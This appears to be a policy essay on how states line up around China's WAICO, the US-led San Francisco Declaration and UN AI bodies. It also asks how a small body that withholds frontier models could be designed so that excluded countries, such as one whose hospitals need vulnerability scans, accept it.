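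Chinese companies seem to have some choice about which models to release openly. Alibaba is among the most prolific publishers of open models, yet it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025. It could hardly have withheld them if the state required openness. Commercial interest therefore probably explains most individual releases, while the government's approval makes them safer for the companies and useful to Chinese diplomacy.

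The commercial case for publishing models could weaken. García Herrero points out that a developer can't charge much for a model that anyone can download, and that fierce competition in China is already reducing profits. She thinks this makes the companies poor investments. But Z.ai's market value rose roughly ninefold in the first half of 2026, even though it publishes its models. Investors may expect it to charge more eventually, perhaps by keeping its best models closed.

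Beijing might also decide to restrict open models. It could do so by adding model weights to its existing list of controlled exports. A model that could break into Chinese power stations, or that gave China a clear military lead, would be an obvious candidate. Public signs still suggest that Beijing favours open models, since Xi endorsed open-source AI in July and WAICO's tasks include supporting it. A ban would also damage China's main offer to developing countries. If several companies suddenly kept their top models closed at the same time, that would be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than if one company did.

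### India uses both sides

India sent a delegation to the Shanghai conference but was the only founding member of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, that didn't join WAICO. The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, suggests that India stayed out because of security concerns and its wider foreign policy. India and China dispute their border, where their soldiers fought in 2020, so India had little reason to help China lead the developing world.

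India has had more success with American companies. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in June that it was extending Project Glasswing to selected organisations in India, including government bodies responsible for cybersecurity in banking, telecoms and power. European banks were still waiting for Mythos in mid-June, though their governments have much older alliances with Washington. A company deciding who gets access may care more about how many people a power grid serves than about treaties. In November, India also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

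The American ban still alarmed people in India. Founders, investors and policy experts debated whether the country should build its own AI infrastructure, invest in open-source alternatives or keep relying on foreign models. The same newspaper describes this as the return of an old debate. It took place mostly on social media, so it is evidence of worry but not of a change in policy.

India's public spending suggests it still has far to go in AI. According to India's World, the government allocated 20 billion rupees to AI for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026 but spent only 3.79 billion, or 19%. That is roughly $40 million, well under 1% of what the hardware for xAI's Colossus cost. These figures predate the ban. If the ban changed India's plans, the effect should appear in actual government spending in the following years.

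Indian companies are using foreign models rather than waiting for a national one. Some start-ups develop a product with an American frontier model and then switch to a Chinese open one, which executives say can cut running costs about tenfold. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation warns that a foreign supplier, American or Chinese, can shut off access "overnight". That is true of a hosted service but not of downloaded weights, so a start-up worried about a sudden cut-off is safer with the Chinese open model.

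India thus keeps its distance from Chinese institutions while its companies use Chinese technology. Keeping that distance may become harder if Beijing promotes WAICO through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that also includes India. But BRICS works by consensus, so India can block it from endorsing WAICO.

### Africa, Latin America and BRICS

Ten of the African Union's 55 members signed WAICO's agreement on the first day, which Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, considers surprisingly few given China's influence on the continent. Three more signed in July. Nigeria and Egypt, two of Africa's three most populous countries, are still not on SESEC's list.

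Ludovika suggests that Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice because they owe China so much for infrastructure. Debt may have played a part, but Angola has borrowed more from China than any other African country and didn't sign. Two months later, Kenya also signed the Norwegian-Finnish call for stronger oversight of frontier models, which suggests it had some choice.

African governments set out their own position in the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which puts development first and which Guey and colleagues place close to WAICO in orientation. The development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, in the Mail & Guardian, argues for more influence over the models themselves. He wants compulsory reports of serious incidents, common safety tests, and a formal voice for countries without frontier developers. He also points out that governments have leverage at home because they can require independent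 tests for public contracts and market access. This would work better for Nigeria or South Africa than for Lesotho, whose market a developer could easily do without. The African Union would have more leverage if its members all set the same conditions.

Latin America is more divided. Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela were founders of WAICO and Dominica joined later, but Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Chile have stayed out. Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela have long been hostile to Washington, so their signatures were predictable. Brazil's signature matters more because Brazil is a large democracy that also belongs to the Global Partnership on AI.

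BRICS members agree more easily on statements than on institutions. Their leaders, including India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, issued a joint statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, calling for the UN to play the central role. Seven of the ten countries that were full members by then (Saudi Arabia's status is unclear) have joined WAICO. Egypt has not, and India and the United Arab Emirates signed the American-led declaration instead.

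### The UN panel and dialogue

Most of these states say the UN is the institution they prefer. In 2024 an advisory body to the secretary-general proposed seven measures on AI, including an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund. Governments committed to the panel and the dialogue that September in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details, and the General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025. The push for them therefore came from the secretary-general's office and a broad mix of governments, not only from China's supporters.

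The panel has 40 experts, who assess research on AI's risks and benefits but may not prescribe policies. In the dialogue, governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a company to delay a model or a government to share one. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a week after the American ban ended. Just beforehand, an opinion article in UN Today called dialogue sensible but said a binding global system wasn't imminent, because the UN needs consensus among states with competing interests while AI changes within months.

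In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two. China and many American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although its job is only to study AI.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports more than one forum. He attended WAICO's signing ceremony and told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His presence gave China's organisation some of the UN's prestige, although WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Basu expects China to use WAICO to prepare common positions and then promote them at the UN.

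China may find this harder than WAICO's membership suggests. China and Zambia lead a UN group of friends for building AI capacity, which has about 80 participants, more than twice WAICO's membership. Joining a group of friends commits a state to very little, so some governments that attended China's seminars evidently saw less reason to sign its treaty.

### One bloc or many deals?

The clearest division is between WAICO and the San Francisco Declaration. None of WAICO's 37 members signed the declaration, which has ten signatories. Looser arrangements have more mixed membership.

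| State | WAICO | San Francisco Declaration | Norwegian-Finnish call |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes |

No country appears in both of the first two columns, but this doesn't prove that countries had to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica. Any state may join WAICO, while a country can enter Pax Silica only if the United States wants it as a partner, and the United States has wanted few. Kenya, for example, might well have signed both if given the chance.

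Developing countries act together when they ask for training, cheaper technology and a larger role for the UN, demands that require little of them and that most can agree on. But they decide separately which institutions to join and whose models to use, and their companies often choose models by price. Joining an organisation that requires so little of its members does not commit even China's closest partners to exclusive loyalty.

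The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," meaning everything from chips to models. The June ban gave customers a reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve. Washington could try to end this by offering its best models only to countries that give up Chinese ones. But many of these countries have never had access to the American models, so they would be giving up something they already use in exchange for a promise of access.

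## Can a small body be designed so that outsiders accept it?

Several existing institutions leave decisions to a few states and give the others some reason to cooperate. Five designs could be adapted to AI releases. Depending on the design, outsiders get a vote, a way to join, a service or a right to complain.

### A small board and a large assembly

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 180 member states, but a board of 35 makes most of its decisions. Each year the outgoing board fills 13 seats with states that are advanced in nuclear technology, including the most advanced state in each region. An assembly of all members elects the other 22. This system guarantees seats for the leading nuclear powers and for every region.

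The assembly also approves the budget and the choice of director general. It can't overrule the board's finding that a country has broken its inspection agreement, so its control over individual decisions is weak.

Outsiders have mostly accepted this arrangement. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has sat on the board since the agency began. Most board decisions need only a simple majority. The board voted 27 to three in February 2006 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, three and a half years after the public learned of Iran's secret nuclear sites. In 1993, by contrast, it reported North Korea within two months of the country's refusal to admit inspectors. The board had the same number of members both times, so the delay over Iran had more to do with politics than with size.

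Reform is even slower. Members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the board to 43 seats, but too few ratified the change. The 35-member board also keeps secrets badly, and its confidential reports on Iran often reached the press within hours. A similar board for AI might leak dangerous test results.

### Restraint in exchange for access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 members. It recognises five nuclear-armed states. The others gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament.

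Many of them complain that the five broke that promise. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five states still have nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Even so, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the original treaty. This suggests that states can keep to a bargain they resent, perhaps because it also restrains their neighbours.

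The nuclear states' promise to disarm under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no deadline and no measure of progress. The non-nuclear states also gave up their best leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the expiring treaty indefinitely. An AI bargain could include a promise that is easier to check, such as a scan of a country's essential software within 30 days of the start of a hold on a model's release.

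To make access to nuclear fuel more dependable, the IAEA keeps a reserve of uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. It set the conditions for using the reserve in advance, but no country had drawn on it by 2025, so the guarantee is untested. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues mention this fuel bank as an example to follow for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would bring advanced AI to countries unable to build it. They warn that the risk of misuse might limit which general-purpose models the partnership could distribute. If a model is good at cyberattacks, the partnership might have to share the model's findings but withhold the model itself.

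### A vote or a market earned by meeting a standard

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Any UN member can join, but newcomers get a vote only if they carry out substantial research in Antarctica. Poland was the first to qualify, in 1977, 16 years after it joined. Today 29 of nearly 60 members can vote.

In the early 1980s Malaysia began a campaign at the UN against the Antarctic Treaty, which it saw as a club of rich countries. The treaty's voting members admitted India and Brazil to their group in 1983 and China in 1985, and let members without a vote attend meetings as observers. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011. A small group can thus weaken opposition by setting membership criteria that outsiders can meet and admitting those best able to lead the opposition.

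But polar research is expensive, and existing voters decide by consensus whether an applicant has done enough. They last admitted a new voter, the Czech Republic, in 2014. Applications from Canada and Belarus have since stalled.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation certify countries whose AI rules meet a shared standard. Each government would remain responsible for its own companies. Participating states would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could deny those countries chips. Certification would therefore protect a country's trade but would not give it a vote on any particular model.

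One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, a small group that the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. In 2000 and 2001 it blacklisted 23 jurisdictions, none of them members, and by October 2006 all had done enough to get off the list. They complied quickly because being listed made banking harder. Russia went from the blacklist to membership in three years, but most of the others complied without becoming members, so the list is better evidence that a small group can pressure outsiders than that outsiders will accept it.

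A standard slows the body down very little in an emergency, because the body has already decided who qualifies. But checking whole countries takes trained inspectors, and AI standards would need frequent revision.

### Letting more states in over time

In 1999 the G7 countries founded the Financial Stability Forum, where regulators discussed risks to the banking system. By 2008 it had members from 12 jurisdictions. That November, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the leaders of the G20 called on it to admit emerging economies. By April 2009 it had become the Financial Stability Board, with 24 jurisdictions, including Brazil, China and India. It later set up six regional groups to consult roughly 70 other jurisdictions.

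The founders had not planned this growth, and it happened only because of a crisis. New members were also not treated as equals. The United States had three seats, while South Africa had one until 2014.

A closed AI body could set dates for adding new seats in its founding agreement. Outsiders would then have a reason to cooperate while they waited, as long as they believed the dates would be kept. Turkey's bid to join the European Union shows how that belief can fade. Turkey became an official candidate in 1999 and passed many of the reforms the EU had asked for, but both the membership talks and the reforms later stalled.

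Adding members did the Financial Stability Board little harm because its standards aren't binding. It would do more harm to a body that can block models. If each member has a 90% chance of agreeing, as assumed earlier, expanding from five members to ten cuts the chance of a unanimous decision from 59% to 35%. Requiring only seven votes out of ten would raise the chance of agreement to about 99%, but the founders would have to give up their vetoes, which the United States and China would probably refuse to do.

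### Reasons, appeals and an end date

A body can also keep its membership fixed and limit how it uses its power. It can publish its reasons for each hold on a release, let outsiders appeal, and end each hold on a set date unless members renew it.

Google's Project Zero already does a version of this in cybersecurity. The team looks for flaws in other companies' software and normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In 2019 the team reported that makers had fixed about 96% of flaws in time. The deadline works because makers know the team will enforce it, though this sometimes means publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed.

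Secrets without a deadline can last much longer. The US National Security Agency reportedly used the flaw behind the WannaCry attack for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the attack tool. Later in 2017, the US government published rules requiring officials to review each flaw they keep secret at least once a year, but outsiders still have no right to appeal.

Who must agree to a renewal matters as much as the date. EU sanctions on named Russians lapse every six months unless every member state agrees to renew them. They were renewed for years, but in March 2025 Hungary got several people removed from the list in return for its consent. If each member of a five-member body again has a 90% chance of voting to renew a hold, the renewal would fail 41% of the time under a unanimity rule, but only about 1% of the time under a simple majority.

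Appeals also take time. Reviews by the ombudsperson for the UN's al-Qaeda list normally take more than six months, which is too slow for decisions about AI.

### Forty hospitals outside the group

An invented case shows how the designs would work in practice. On 1 January, a body of five states withholds a model for six months because the model can break into many kinds of software. A network of 40 hospitals in a non-member state keeps its patient records on a system made by a local company. No hospital in a member state uses this system, so nobody there will look for its flaws.

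Suppose an open model becomes equally good at attacks after five months, which is within the range UK AISI has measured. The local company needs one month to write a fix, and the hospitals need two to install it. Someone therefore has to tell the company about the flaws by the end of February.

| Design | What the hospitals receive | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model on 1 July, a month after attackers get an equivalent | No |
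| Board and assembly, on the IAEA's calendar | Their government can lobby the board in March and complain to the assembly in September | Only if the board calls a special meeting |
| Restraint for access | A list of flaws in their system within 30 days | Yes, if the body keeps its promise |
| Certification | The same list, if their country qualified before January | Only for a certified country |
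| Planned enlargement | Perhaps a briefing for the health ministry, and a vote on later holds | Unlikely |
| Reasons, appeal and end date | A public notice on 1 January and an answer to an appeal within 30 days | Yes, if they win |

A seat on the body matters to the government, but it does little for the country's hospitals in these six months. They need a service, such as a scan. But a right to a scan gives the government no influence over the next hold, so a body that wants both the hospitals and the government to accept it has to use more than one design.

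The scans themselves need not be expensive. UK AISI estimated that each long attempt with a closed model would cost $85. At that price, if each of the 188 UN members outside the body submitted ten systems and each system took 100 such attempts, the total would be about $16 million. A withheld model might cost more to run, and people would have to check the results.

Secrecy is the bigger problem, because whoever runs the scans learns how to break into another country's hospitals, and governments may not trust the body's members with that knowledge. A neutral operator would help, but the model could then be stolen from the operator too. A public notice that named the records system would help attackers, so the body should publish only the general danger and tell the software's maker the rest in private.

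The end date doesn't protect the hospitals either, because it comes a month too late. The body could instead end the hold after six months or when an equally good open model appears, whichever comes first.

A guarantee of this kind could also change what an excluded state does. In the earlier numerical example, a state that saw a 40% chance of lasting access valued the group's terms at 35 and its own alternative at 40, so it left. If the group guaranteed defensive help worth 20% of full access even during a cut-off, its terms would be worth 47 and the state would stay. But accepting the terms while keeping its own alternative was worth 51. The guarantee would have to be worth about 27% of full access to remove the state's reason to pay for an alternative as well.

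### A new international agency

Some critics would prefer a new institution to a better-designed club. The Norwegian-Finnish call asked UN members to explore one, and Ed Davey, leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, wanted an AI safety agency modelled on the IAEA, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Ho and colleagues describe an organisation that would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They doubt that its standards could keep up with AI, and see no easy way to get states to take part.

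An agency would also take time to build. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. A new agency would still need a board, so its founders would face the same argument about who sits on it. The hospitals would be no better off than under the board and assembly.

### A network of testers

Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet governance, would rather connect many national institutions than create a single overseer. His model in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) comes from internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own teams to deal with attacks. In 1990 they created a forum where these teams could share what they learned, but none of the teams ran the internet. Brookings' *Network architecture for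 global AI policy* likewise argues that many centres can work on different problems at the same time.

In AI, testing institutes would use common methods, so that a result from London could be compared with one from Nairobi. An outside authority would accredit institutes that could handle dangerous models safely. Komaitis points out that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks that testers in Silicon Valley miss. For example, only a local institute would have much reason to test the hospitals' records system.

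But the institute would need the model, which the body is withholding. In 1988 anyone with an infected computer had a copy of the worm to study, but a frontier model sits on its developer's servers, and even the best-funded institute can't demand to see it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls UK AISI's earlier access "a system of patronage".

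The network would therefore work best alongside a small body that had to give accredited institutes access to the model during a hold. More people could then leak or steal the model. The arrangement would also need funding that few governments have provided so far. Even the American testing office gets only about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

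### An assembly of ordinary people

The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants citizens to have a say. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which she wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compares the race between the United States and China to a stag hunt, a game in which each player would rather cooperate but fears that the other won't.

Suppose two countries each get 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Slowing down is then the better choice for a country that thinks the other is more than 57% likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang think countries can be that confident only if they have verification and a witness that all sides believe. They propose a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as the witness.

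If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 7, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness could help. It is also unclear whether the Chinese or US government would believe an assembly that it didn't control, or whether Chinese members could speak freely.

Another essay by Landemore, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages of public consultation. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, and could have a draft within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online. Finally, national assemblies would feed into a global one, ideally convened by the UN. The result would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

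Parts of this have worked on a smaller scale. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. But letting companies run the first stage is risky because they have an interest in the result. Landemore also cites an Economist investigation, which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison.

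The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* argues that Landemore's broader plan to replace elected politicians would make government undemocratic. That criticism has less force against an assembly that only advises.

Speed is a more practical limit. France's citizens' convention on climate, which Landemore cites as a precedent, took almost nine months, so our six-month hold would have ended before such an assembly reported. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could instead set limits on officials' emergency powers in advance and later review whether they acted legitimately. It could decide, for example, that no hold may begin without a plan to warn hospitals outside the group.

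### Geneva and Manchester in 2027

Governments will have at least two chances to discuss such rules in 2027. A global AI summit takes place in Geneva in June. The G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

The policy researchers Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to agree on a common position before Geneva. They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined markets only to companies that accept mandatory testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Governments could use the same leverage to demand that the body deciding on releases publish its reasons and hear appeals. They can't refuse a model that isn't offered to them, but they could restrict the developer's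 other products.

In Manchester, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to reach agreement on a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI benefits the public. None of these aims would give outsiders a vote or access to a withheld model. But Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, which could be a first step towards a network like the one Komaitis wants.

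Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. President Trump has dismissed such guardrails. According to a Politico analysis relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, few people know what form the compact will take, and private talks are expected to come before any visible progress.

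According to the same analysis, Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown achieved when Britain last chaired the G20, in 2009. The Financial Stability Board took in its new members that year, but a financial crisis helped Brown persuade the other G20 members.

The G20 is itself a closed body. It admitted the African Union in 2023, but in November 2025 Trump said that South Africa, a founding member, would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami. States outside the G20 would have more reason to accept a compact if it specified how they could join and what they would receive during a hold. They could agree to demand these terms at the Geneva meeting, five months before the Miami summit.
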